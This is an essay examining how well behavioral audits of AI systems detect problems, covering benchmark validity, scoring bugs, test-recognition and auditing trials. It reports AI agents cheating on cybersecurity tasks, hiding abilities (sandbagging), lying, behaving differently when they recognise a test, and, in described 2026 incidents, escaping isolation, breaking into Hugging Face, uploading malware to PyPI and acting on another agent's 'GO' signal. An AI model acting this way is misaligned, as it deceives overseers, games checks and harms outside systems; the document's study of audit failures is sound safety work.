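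The framework does not specify how much evidence is enough. Salaudeen and colleagues call their ratings of the GPQA claims subjective, and say that AI research still lacks an explicit account of how properties such as reasoning relate to one another and to observable behavior. A vendor that certifies honesty without such an account has much the same problem as a polygraph examiner, who can show a change on the chart but has no tested theory of what caused it.

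### A review of 445 benchmarks

Researchers who publish tests of language models often leave out basic evidence that the tests are valid. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark. A keyword search and an AI model first narrowed 46,114 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences to 522, and 29 expert reviewers then selected the 445. The reviewers recorded how each article defined what it was measuring, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its conclusions.

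Of the articles, 21.8 percent did not define the property they tested. The reviewers considered the definition contested in 47.8 percent of the rest, so only about 41 percent of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks, which made up 8.1 percent of the total and are the closest to behavioral audits, often tested contested properties such as "harmlessness."

Only 16.0 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of most articles could not tell a real difference between models from chance. Just over half (53.4 percent) presented any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3 percent used only the data that was easiest to obtain.

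These percentages are approximate because the reviewers often disagreed. On the 46 articles that two people reviewed, average agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Most of the benchmarks measure capability, and academics wrote many of them, so commercial audits could be better or worse. But all 445 articles had passed peer review at selective conferences, while a vendor's private test gets that kind of scrutiny only if the vendor arranges it.

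### Errors in the audit software

Li and colleagues looked for a different kind of failure, in which the benchmark may be sound but the software that checks it is not. They studied audits that edit test questions and record whether the scores move. Rewording a question should leave the score alone, while changing the property under test should usually alter it. They ran such an audit on two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, using 200 questions from each of five safety benchmarks, and ran into five kinds of failure:

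- Some edits never reached the scorer. The software changed the answer labels in one file, but the scorer built its questions in another. On two benchmarks, every "edited" question was identical to the original, so a stable score would have looked like robustness.
- The software could not read many answers. On a benchmark of truthfulness, it understood only 44 percent of Qwen's answers and counted the rest as wrong.
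- The scoring did not follow the benchmark's rules. Mistral's score of 0.99 on a test of stereotypes looked like excellent fairness, but the software had marked the stereotyped sentence as the correct answer. The model was choosing stereotypes almost every time.
- The error bars were wrong because the software treated each original question and its edited version as unrelated.
- One summary number had opposite meanings on different benchmarks. A score that doesn't move is a bad sign on a test of truthfulness but can be a good sign on a test of bias such as BBQ.

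The team introduced one of the scoring errors while fixing another fault. A new scorer searched for two answer words among the model's 50 most likely next words, usually found neither, and defaulted to the more common answer. The results looked plausible, and the team noticed the error only when it examined the raw output.

Li and colleagues then applied a six-point check to all ten combinations of model and benchmark. Three were ineligible because the measure did not suit the benchmark or the edits did not reach the scorer. Three used unvalidated scorers, and two failed numerical checks, for instance because the model did little better than guessing. The remaining two passed every check in use at the time, but the team classed them as exploratory.

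No combination counted as confirmatory, but none could have passed all six checks because two were only proposals. This result is therefore not evidence against the five benchmarks. The errors are better evidence because they happened, although one team's experience can't show how common they are among vendors. Li and colleagues want auditors to publish a log of every error they find, including the wrong number it produced and how much the correction changed it.

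### Repeated runs and changed instructions

AI agents do not behave identically each time, so Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Five runs are enough to show that behavior varies but too few to establish a low rate in any one situation. An agent that cheats in 13 percent of runs has an even chance of completing five without cheating.

Averaging over many scenarios helps, but the results remain uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. In cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 60, according to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*. If the runs were independent, two models with the same tendency to cheat would differ by at least that much about half the time. These results therefore don't justify ranking one model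 above the other.

Instructions can affect a test's results more than chance does. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study from the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 tasks from Cybench, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a system to find a hidden string. Many models searched the internet for published solutions or read the answer from the test's files. Kouremetis then repeated the tasks with an instruction to solve them legitimately, and again with a list of prohibited behavior and a warning that cheating meant automatic failure. The cheating rate fell from 33.0 percent to 8.5 percent under the strictest version, but the instructions increased cheating in four models.

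The study ran each combination of model, task and instructions once, for a total of 1,518 runs. This gives good evidence about the average effect across models, but the increases for particular models could partly be chance. The stricter instructions also changed the rules of the task, not just their wording, so some change in behavior was reasonable. *Quickly assessing reward hacking like behavior in LLMs*, a smaller test with four scenarios, also found that results were highly sensitive to variations in the prompt.

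A cheating rate therefore describes an agent operating under a particular set of instructions. If a developer adds a rule against cheating before an audit, the lower rate is a fair result only if the agent customers use has the same rule.

### Would two vendors agree?

The direct way to check would be to have two vendors independently audit the same version of a system for the same property and compare their verdicts. If they reached opposite verdicts on the same claim, at least one would be wrong. Agreement would not prove them right, since both could make the same mistake.

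Three investigations of cheating on Cybench, which are only roughly comparable, found very different rates. Kouremetis reports that NIST found cheating in 0.3 percent of logs, a study called Meerkat found it in 3.4 percent of successful runs, and the Dreadnode study found it in 37.1 percent of successful runs under the original instructions. Kouremetis concludes that the problem is ten times worse than the earlier audits suggested.

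That conclusion goes further than the comparison allows. NIST counted all runs, while the other two counted only successful ones. In the Dreadnode study, models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks, but only 26.1 percent without cheating, so successful cheating occurred in about 15 percent of all runs. This is still about 50 times NIST's figure. But the investigations covered different models, and NIST used data that others had collected for different purposes. Newer models may cheat more, or Dreadnode may have detected cheating that NIST's tool missed. Finding out would require applying both methods to the same transcripts.

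Other tests of cheating are no easier to compare:

| Test | Tasks | Models | Reported cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan | 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks | 20 | 0.8 to 62.8 percent |
| Thaman | Multi-step tasks with shortcuts | 13 | 0 to 13.9 percent |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cybersecurity tasks | 5 | 7.8 to 14.1 percent, including failed attempts |
| Kouremetis | 23 cybersecurity tasks | 22 | 37.1 percent of successful runs, on average |

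A buyer cannot meaningfully compare a 10 percent rate from one row with a 10 percent rate from another. If a regulator set a maximum cheating rate without specifying the test, developers could choose the most lenient one.

There is even less evidence about whole audits. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) observe in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most approaches to evaluating AI lack empirical evidence that they are usable and effective. They tried their own framework, which combines interviews with a review of technical evidence, on two real systems and asked six experts for their opinions. The results were encouraging but, by their own description, early. However, expert approval and useful findings in two cases do not show whether a second team would have found the same problems.

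### What the cheating scores can establish

Gray Swan's comparison avoids some of these difficulties because one organization tested all 20 models on the same scenarios. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be chance, and a scoring error could explain it only if it affected the two models very differently. A buyer choosing between them for similar tasks therefore has good reason to prefer GPT-6.2 Astra.

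Smaller gaps between scores deserve less weight. Gemini 4 Neon's score of 8.0 percent is just above the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5, but Neon's score is uncertain too, so the test provides only weak evidence that the two models differ. The interval also doesn't account for kinds of situations that the scenarios leave out.

Scores on tests of cheating are weak evidence of how often a model will cheat when customers use it, because customers have different tasks and instructions and models may behave differently when they recognize a test. The scores also do not show what rate of cheating is acceptable, which would be lower for an agent that handles payments than for one that organizes files.

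Cheating rates also vary widely among models from the same developer, so a developer's name is a poor substitute for a test result. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs, more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0 to 19.5 percent of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash.

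## How often do audits find a problem that is known to be there?

Researchers have tested auditors in several trials by planting problems in models. Detection rates range from 13 percent, for an AI agent working alone on one hard case, to 100 percent, in a trial with three flawed models. The results depend heavily on how the researchers planted the problem and on what the auditors could do with the model. Some trials did not measure false alarms.

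### Testing people and testing copies of a model

Polygraph researchers had to stage mock crimes to know in advance who was guilty. They still could not test the same person once as guilty and once as innocent under identical conditions, because people remember the first test.

A developer can copy an AI model and train a flaw into the copy, so that the two models differ in little else. If an auditor flags the flawed copy and clears the original, the flaw is the likely reason. The developer can also reset the model to the same starting state before every test and give identical copies to several vendors.

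A human team that has learned the answer cannot attempt the same trial again. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, add that it is nearly impossible to recruit enough experts for statistically meaningful results. They built AI auditing agents that can start the same investigation from scratch any number of times, so researchers can compare two auditing tools on the same case.

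Audits still need to be tested on a variety of flaws. Auditing one flawed model 100 times shows how consistently the audit finds that flaw, but it shows little about whether the audit would find a different one.

### A blind trial from beginning to end

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a trial at the UK AI Security Institute that shows the whole procedure. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test, which could make a dangerous model look harmless.

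A "red team" of three or four people trained five models. Two were sandbaggers, which did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove the flaw was there. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The other three models were clean, and their scores could not fall more than five points below those of the model they were trained from. The red team could also give any model odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, to provoke false alarms from the auditors.

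A "blue team" of similar size then received the five models and their test scores without knowing which were which. The two teams had already played a practice game to look for information leaks. Such leaks are easy to overlook. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) planted flaws in models that predict stroke patients' outcomes, and the auditor could see only the models' predictions. Before the trial began, they discovered that their software's error messages exposed the layer of code that added the flaw. They fixed the messages and logged every query so that they could check whether the auditor had tried to access anything other than the predictions.

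The blue team was limited to 160 person-hours in the first phase, when it could question the models, read transcripts and examine the models' internal activity, and another 80 in the second, when it could also train them. To win, it had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90 percent to every sandbagger and no more than 50 percent to every clean model, and a referee had to find its evidence clear. Liu and Yang fixed their scoring rules before the first run and had a program apply them, so their scoring did not depend on a referee's discretion.

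The blue team lost, classifying only one of the five models correctly in the first phase. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three clean models. In the second phase, it trained the models on a single correct answer, and the missed sandbagger's scores jumped. But clean models sometimes improved too, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly. Without clean models, the trial would not have revealed these false alarms, and an auditor could have earned a perfect score by flagging every model.

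This test was deliberately hard because the red team was trying to win. In the practice game, where the red team made little effort, simple questioning mostly worked, although the blue team missed one of the two sandbagging models. Taylor and colleagues warn that ten models and one blue team are too few to estimate a detection rate.

### Results from other trials

In the best-known trial of this kind, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring system used in its training and to conceal that it did so. Three of four human teams found the hidden objective, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*.

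Bricken and colleagues gave the same model to their AI investigator, which succeeded in 13 percent of attempts. It tended to fixate on its early guesses. When they ran many investigators in parallel and pooled the findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent, about the chance of at least one success in four independent attempts at 13 percent each. Both figures may be too high, because the team had used this case to develop the investigator.

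Tools for reading the model's internal activity and searching its training data were key to the agent's success. An outside vendor usually has neither. Brundage and colleagues describe black-box access, in which evaluators can only send queries and observe the outputs, as typical of current third-party evaluations. A vendor with only black-box access therefore cannot cite these results as evidence for its own audits.

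Anthropic tested its audit procedure in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and Bricken, 2026). The company trained three models to sabotage its work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model. A researcher who reviews results in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to review these and identified all five models correctly.

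The automated agent would have done much worse alone. Its overall report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had almost always flagged the sabotage in individual transcripts, but that evidence was lost when it summarized thousands of them. The researcher recovered it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. A vendor that relies on averages could miss the same evidence. The saboteurs were easier to catch because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

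*AuditBench* covers many more cases. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favoring Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, making ten guesses about the hidden behavior each time. An examination counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right.

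The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. It used a helper model to write many openings, which the audited model continued as plain text outside the usual chat format. A vendor limited to an ordinary chat interface might not be able to do this. Another tool, meant to make models more honest by altering their internal activity, lowered success to 22.3 percent. The models began reporting faults they did not have, and the investigator followed false leads.

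How the flaw was planted mattered about as much as which tool the investigator used. Averaged across tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3 percent of attempts on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behavior from documents describing it, and 22.2 percent on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had stronger training against confessing. In the hardest group, no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than 2.1 points. Every model in *AuditBench* has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure how often an audit would raise a false alarm on a clean model. The investigator also got ten guesses per attempt, far more than a customer would allow.

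Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of one model, then trained a small add-on that made the copies describe what they had learned. The add-on had a 59 percent success rate when attached to the *AuditBench* models. They report 53 percent for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0 percent for their own tool, so the improvement may be only about one percentage point.

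Shenoy and colleagues also applied the add-on to Taylor and colleagues' two sandbagging models, which then described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their answers. Other flawed models, which did not sandbag, described it in 15.8 percent of theirs. Such answers are useful evidence that a model sandbags, but far from conclusive. The result may also overstate how well the add-on works, since Shenoy and colleagues used a version that they had found to work better on these two models.

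The highest detection rate in a larger trial comes from the stroke models. Liu and Yang had GPT-6 Astra audit 24 flawed and 8 clean models three times each, and it found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 audits of flawed models. But it also reported many other problems, and of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60 percent failed. Most of the failed reports described real but very small effects, while 15 percent of all the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. These models take only 25 inputs, so finding a flaw in one is much easier than searching everything a language model might do, and a simple script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws.

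| Trial | Auditor | Planted problems found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks and colleagues | Four human teams | By 3 of 4 teams | No clean models |
| Taylor and colleagues, first phase | One human team | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 clean models |
| Treutlein and colleagues | One researcher with an AI agent | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 clean models |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, best tool | AI agent | 58.0 percent of attempts | No clean models |
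| Liu and Yang | AI model | 69 of 72 attempts | 60 percent of checkable reports failed the check |

### Lie detectors for language models

A reliable lie detector would let an auditor question a model directly instead of waiting for it to misbehave. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four candidates. Two are probes, which look for signs of lying in the model's internal activity. The third asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspected lie and uses the probabilities it gives to each answer. The fourth is another AI model that reads the transcript, including any reasoning the tested model wrote before answering.

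The tests measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing scores 0.5. In the easier test, models had written instructions to lie about trivia they knew. In the harder one, the lying came from training. One model, for example, had learned to treat every user as a woman. It used feminine forms when translating a user's sentence into French, but when asked directly, it denied knowing the user's gender.

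| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on true and false statements | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Probabilities on unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These figures are medians. A vendor that had validated the third detector only on prompted lies could have truthfully advertised 85 percent balanced accuracy, even though the detector performed no better than chance on trained lies.

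On the accuracy index used for the polygraph, the detectors' scores fell from between 0.87 and 0.93 to between 0.62 and 0.75. The detectors still ranked lies above honest answers more often than not, but Cooney and colleagues had set the detectors' thresholds using ordinary conversations, and those thresholds worked badly on the trained models. An earlier study had reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 percent of honest ones. Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in the code that set the probe's threshold, and the share of deceptive answers caught fell to 73.2 percent.

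The AI judge that read the models' reasoning did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test's design partly explains this score. To be sure that a model was lying, the researchers kept only cases in which its written reasoning revealed what it believed, and the judge could read the same reasoning. The judge would have much less evidence if a model lied without writing down its reasons.

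### How many planted problems are enough?

Small trials leave detection rates very uncertain. If three of four teams succeed, the estimated detection rate is 75 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 19 to 99 percent. If each team's true chance of success were 19 percent, three or more of the four would succeed about one time in 40. If it were 99.4 percent, at least one team would fail about as often.

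A perfect score proves less than it seems to, too. If an audit detects a share *p* of flawed models, the chance that it catches all *n* models in a trial is

*p* × *p* × … × *p* = *p*ⁿ

To show with 95 percent confidence that its detection rate *p* is at least 90 percent, a vendor needs a score that it would reach no more than 5 percent of the time if *p* were exactly 90 percent. Detecting the problem in 29 out of 29 flawed models meets that standard, because 0.9²⁹ is 0.047, but 28 out of 28 falls just short, because 0.9²⁸ is 0.052. With one miss, the vendor needs 45 detections out of 46. Showing a detection rate of at least 95 percent with the same confidence requires a perfect score on 59 flawed models, and showing at least 99 percent requires a perfect score on 299.

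The same arithmetic applies to false alarms, so a vendor would need to correctly clear 29 out of 29 clean models to show a false positive rate of no more than 10 percent. By this standard, Anthropic's perfect score on five models supports a detection rate of at least 37 percent and a false positive rate of at most 78 percent. The score is still evidence of skill, since coin tosses would get all five right only one time in 32, but it does not show that the audit rarely misses a sabotaging model.

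Repeated runs are a tempting way to enlarge a sample, but they do not count as separate cases. Liu and Yang adjusted for this with a standard formula. If auditors examine each model *m* times, and ρ is the correlation between the results for the same model, then *n* runs are worth only

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

independent ones. When ρ is 0, every run counts in full. When ρ is 1, the 72 runs are worth 24, one for each flawed model. Their published interval of 80 to 99 percent is what 24 independent cases would give, so the extra runs added almost nothing. Treating all 72 as independent would have raised the lower limit to 88 percent.

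*AuditBench* has the same limitation. Each tool was tested 16 times on each of 56 models, for a total of 896 attempts, but those models covered only 14 different behaviors. The investigator with no extra tools recognized models that withheld information to protect animals in 60 of 64 attempts, and models that deferred to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. More attempts would measure those two rates more precisely, but would not show how well the investigator would do on a fifteenth behavior.

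In the trial by Marks and colleagues, all four teams examined the same model, so even 29 successful teams would have shown only that teams can usually find that model's flaw. A vendor instead needs to test its own team on many different flaws.

Adding more AI auditors helps less if they make the same mistakes. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that if the correlation between auditors' errors is 0.5, a group of any size is no more effective than two independent auditors. They also warn that an AI auditor built on the same family of models as the system it audits is likely to share that system's blind spots. The 0.5 figure is illustrative, but a vendor could measure the correlation for its own auditors by recording which planted flaws each one missed.

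### Are planted problems like natural ones?

A vendor could pass a large blind trial and still miss the flaws that matter if those flaws differ from the ones researchers plant. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this could affect their models. Training a model narrowly on one behavior changes a small and fairly recognizable part of it, while a flaw that develops over the whole of training may be more spread out and harder to find.

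In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the method of planting a problem in a model affects how easily it is found. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted problem.) They gave small models harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Tools that read a model's internal activity still found some versions far more easily than others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into the model's original training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise. They were generally much harder to find when a model had learned them from another model's answers.

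Planting a flaw can also damage the model in ways that make an audit harder. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) describes two models that showed a planted flaw equally often, although one had started repeating itself in ordinary conversation. Across 19 such models, one tool for reading internal activity worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. Wang and colleagues recommend checking that a planted flaw leaves the model's knowledge, conversation and reasoning close to the original's. They also suggest averaging the flawed model's parameters with the original's, which repairs some of the damage but can weaken the flaw.

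Planted problems may therefore be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues note that their sandbaggers might be harder to catch than a model that learned to sandbag by accident, because direct training left no written reasoning for an auditor to read. A single detection rate can't be corrected for this, because nobody knows whether it is too high or too low. It is better to plant each flaw in several ways and report the results separately, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Separate results show whether a vendor can find a flaw only when it was planted by the method that is easiest to detect.

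Deception is a harder case because researchers may not know whether they have planted it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples it can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Suppose researchers train a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The model may simply be producing a trained response, without aiming to mislead Alice. A detector that works on this model might not work on one that plans its deceptions.

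Instructions to lie create other ambiguities. A model told to play a secret agent may just be role-playing. Some prompts also seem to change what a model believes, and if they do, its false statement is sincere. Smith and colleagues consider planting problems a promising technique, but point out that a model's beliefs and motives are about as hard to establish after the training that plants a problem as before it.

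Varying the situation is a partial remedy. A dog that whines at the door to get into the garden may be trying to fool its owner, or may just have learned that whining works. If it keeps whining when its owner is obviously skeptical, learned habit is the more likely explanation. Cooney and colleagues did a related check by giving their models unfamiliar tasks in which the hidden belief would matter. Models trained to believe something about the user's gender acted on that belief in 60 percent of these cases for one base model and 78 percent for the other. But proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so trials can include only lies that researchers already have some way to expose, which may exclude the most dangerous ones.

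These difficulties matter most to a vendor that claims to detect deceptive intent. Researchers can score a test for specific harmful behavior, such as giving Alice wrong answers, deleting data, inventing citations or underperforming without a password, even if they don't know why a model does it. Vendors can therefore validate these tests now, while researchers still disagree about what counts as deception.

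A vendor could also check its tests against natural flaws that have already come to light, by running them on an older version of a model that later misbehaved in use and seeing whether they would have given a warning. Such cases are realistic but include only flaws that somebody noticed, much as field studies of the polygraph included only crimes that ended in a confession. An audit might do well on these flaws because they were easier to find. Planted problems avoid that bias, since the researchers know about every flaw they planted, including those that no auditor finds.

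## Do audit results hold once the system is in use?

An audit that finds most planted problems can still be a poor guide to how a system will behave with customers. The model may recognize the test and act differently, customers may use it in conditions the auditor never tried, or the developer may change it after the audit. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed serious incidents in 2026. After investigating its own, Anthropic concluded that its pre-release auditing had not warned it of misbehavior this severe.

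### When a model recognizes the test

Researchers can measure evaluation awareness by asking a model whether a conversation comes from a test, or by counting how often it brings up the possibility unprompted.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell tests from real use. It used 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its purpose was to accomplish a task or to measure performance. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models each scored higher than their predecessors. A 2025 study found scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work, but it used different transcripts and questions, so the two studies' scores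 do not show a trend.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues also collected figures on unprompted remarks about being tested. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of its runs on tests for scheming, the covert pursuit of a model's own goals. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report published with the model, Anthropic gave a rate that rose from 20 to 80 percent during training. These are minimum figures, because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

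Recognition does not distort an audit unless it changes what the model does. Suppose a model treats a share *a* of test runs as tests, and mistakes a share *b* of real tasks for tests. It misbehaves at rate *t* when it treats a situation as a test and at rate *r* when it treats it as real. If the tasks are otherwise alike, then

rate in use − rate in the audit = (*a* − *b*)(*r* − *t*)

Suppose a model classifies 80 percent of audit runs and 10 percent of customer runs as tests. It misbehaves in 1 percent of the runs it classifies as tests and 5 percent of those it classifies as real use. The audit would then find misbehavior in 1.8 percent of runs, while customers would see it in 4.6 percent. If the model misbehaved at the same rate in both cases, the audit result would match what customers see even if the model recognized every test.

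Measurements of *a* are now fairly common, but evidence on the gap between *r* and *t* is scarcer and mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' behavior changes little when they say they are being tested. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported a "moderate effect" for Claude Opus 4.6, which generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. The company did not think this was hiding important problems. However, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that at least one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would be unreliable.

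Recognizing a test can also make a model behave worse. When Anthropic simulated one of its 2026 incidents, its newer models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they had stated that the environment was fake. Such an audit could exaggerate the danger. But models also mistake real situations for tests. In the actual incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic suggests that training in simulated environments may bias its models toward that conclusion. It first treated such statements as evidence of what the model believed, but later said it should not have made such strong claims. An auditor who excuses harmful actions because the model called them part of a test could be making a serious mistake.

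### Conditions the auditor did not test

In July 2026, OpenAI models in internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes several conditions that an ordinary audit would probably not have included.

OpenAI ran the models internally without the safeguards that customers' versions have. In a test that OpenAI built afterward, adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. A vendor that audited only the customer product might therefore have seen almost none of this behavior, while one that tested only the model without these additions would have greatly overstated the risk to ChatGPT users. Both results could be correct,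 so the audit report has to state which setup the vendor tested.

Many of the tasks were also extremely hard. The set of 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident. OpenAI found that some agents tried increasingly risky strategies as they kept working. In Anthropic's incidents, single runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. Lim and Neo's audit of overeager coding agents added at most three exchanges to each session, so it could not have shown what an agent does after failing for a day.

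The agents also influenced one another. One agent noted that it should not attack Hugging Face and paused, but it continued after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as authorization. Some agents refused to take part. Testing one agent at a time cannot show how it responds to pressure from others, which is one reason Davis and colleagues treat interactions among several AI systems as a separate subject for audits.

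Unfamiliar conditions can have a large effect even without an incident. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI had five of the company's models write new replies to about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. They then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with the rates in the models' actual use. For three recent models, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. That is encouraging for outside vendors, who can rarely see private conversations. But old chat conversations contain little of the work that agents do, and for the six kinds of misbehavior most connected with that work, such as misrepresenting which tasks the model had completed, the errors were about 37 times larger than for the rest.

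### Changes after the audit

An audit describes one version of a system with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. Some vendors handle later changes by retesting on a fixed schedule, such as the quarterly one the AIUC-1 certificate requires.

Quarterly tests are better than a single test, but models change faster than that. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series between August 2025 and March 2026, or about one every ten weeks. If new versions arrive every *T* weeks, audits take place every *Q* weeks, *T* is no longer than *Q*, and the two schedules are unrelated, the average share of time during which customers have the version last audited is

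*T* / (2*Q*)

If a new version is released every ten weeks and audits take place every 13, the certificate would describe the model in use 38 percent of the time (10/26) and an older model the other 62 percent. Testing every new version before release would close that gap.

A model's behavior can change between releases. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in service than from one model to the next. They could not isolate the cause, partly because OpenAI had changed the models' instructions during that time. A model's name and version number are therefore not enough to show that an audit still applies.

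Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors periodically review slow-moving matters, such as a company's governance, and continuously monitor fast-changing ones, such as the system's settings. Auditors would also conduct a new review after a major release or serious incident. This implies that auditors should repeat a behavioral audit when a system gains new tools or wider permissions, or loses a safeguard, even if the model stays the same. For example, testing an agent that can only read files does not show what it will do when it can delete them. The developer would have to tell the vendor about such changes, because the vendor often cannot see them.

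A fixed expiry date is still useful as a fallback, since customers can start using a system differently even if the system itself hasn't changed. Three months is a convention, because no study has established how long behavioral results normally stay valid. Retesting everything after every small edit would be expensive, so a vendor could run a short set of tests after minor changes and save the full audit for major ones. It would need to know the smallest deterioration the short set could detect.

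### What earlier tests had reported

An audit has *predictive validity* if its results forecast the system's later behavior. This is a form of criterion validity in which the outcome comes after the test. The 2026 incidents only partly show whether audits have it.

Anthropic's September assessment covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four occurred during cybersecurity exercises rather than customer use. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python programs. Fifteen systems installed the software, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

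The record of earlier tests is clearest for Mythos 5. Anthropic trained two versions, one with extra training that rewarded it for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked a task. The other version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between past runs, and the scores were comparable to those of an earlier model, Mythos Preview. Employees found the version without the extra training much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks removing the training was a mistake.

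The tests had therefore pointed in the right direction but had not shown how bad the behavior could be. Anthropic's earlier system cards had also described milder forms of the two faults it found in the incidents, recklessness and a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing. But the company had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was real with signs that it was simulated.

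After the incident it built such a test:

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action | Involved in one of the four incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82 percent | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39 percent | No |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33 percent | No |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31 percent | No |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22 percent | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21 percent | Yes, an early version |

Mythos 5 stands out on the test, but Anthropic designed the test after learning what Mythos 5 had done, so this is not a successful forecast. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 had lower rates on the test than three models with no incident. That does not prove the test worthless, because the final Opus 4.6 may differ from the early version, and some models may have spent less time in the faulty exercises and so had fewer chances to cause an incident. Nobody can compare the models' incident rates without knowing how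 much each model ran in those conditions.

The record shows even less about the other cases. Opus 4.7 was a released model, but Anthropic's summary of its incident gives no earlier score. A fourth Claude model in the incidents was for internal research. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was also an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release, so a pre-release audit would not have applied. While watching the models at work in late May, an OpenAI team saw agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not grasp what this meant, and the company failed to act on the warning.

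### Incidents that nobody counts

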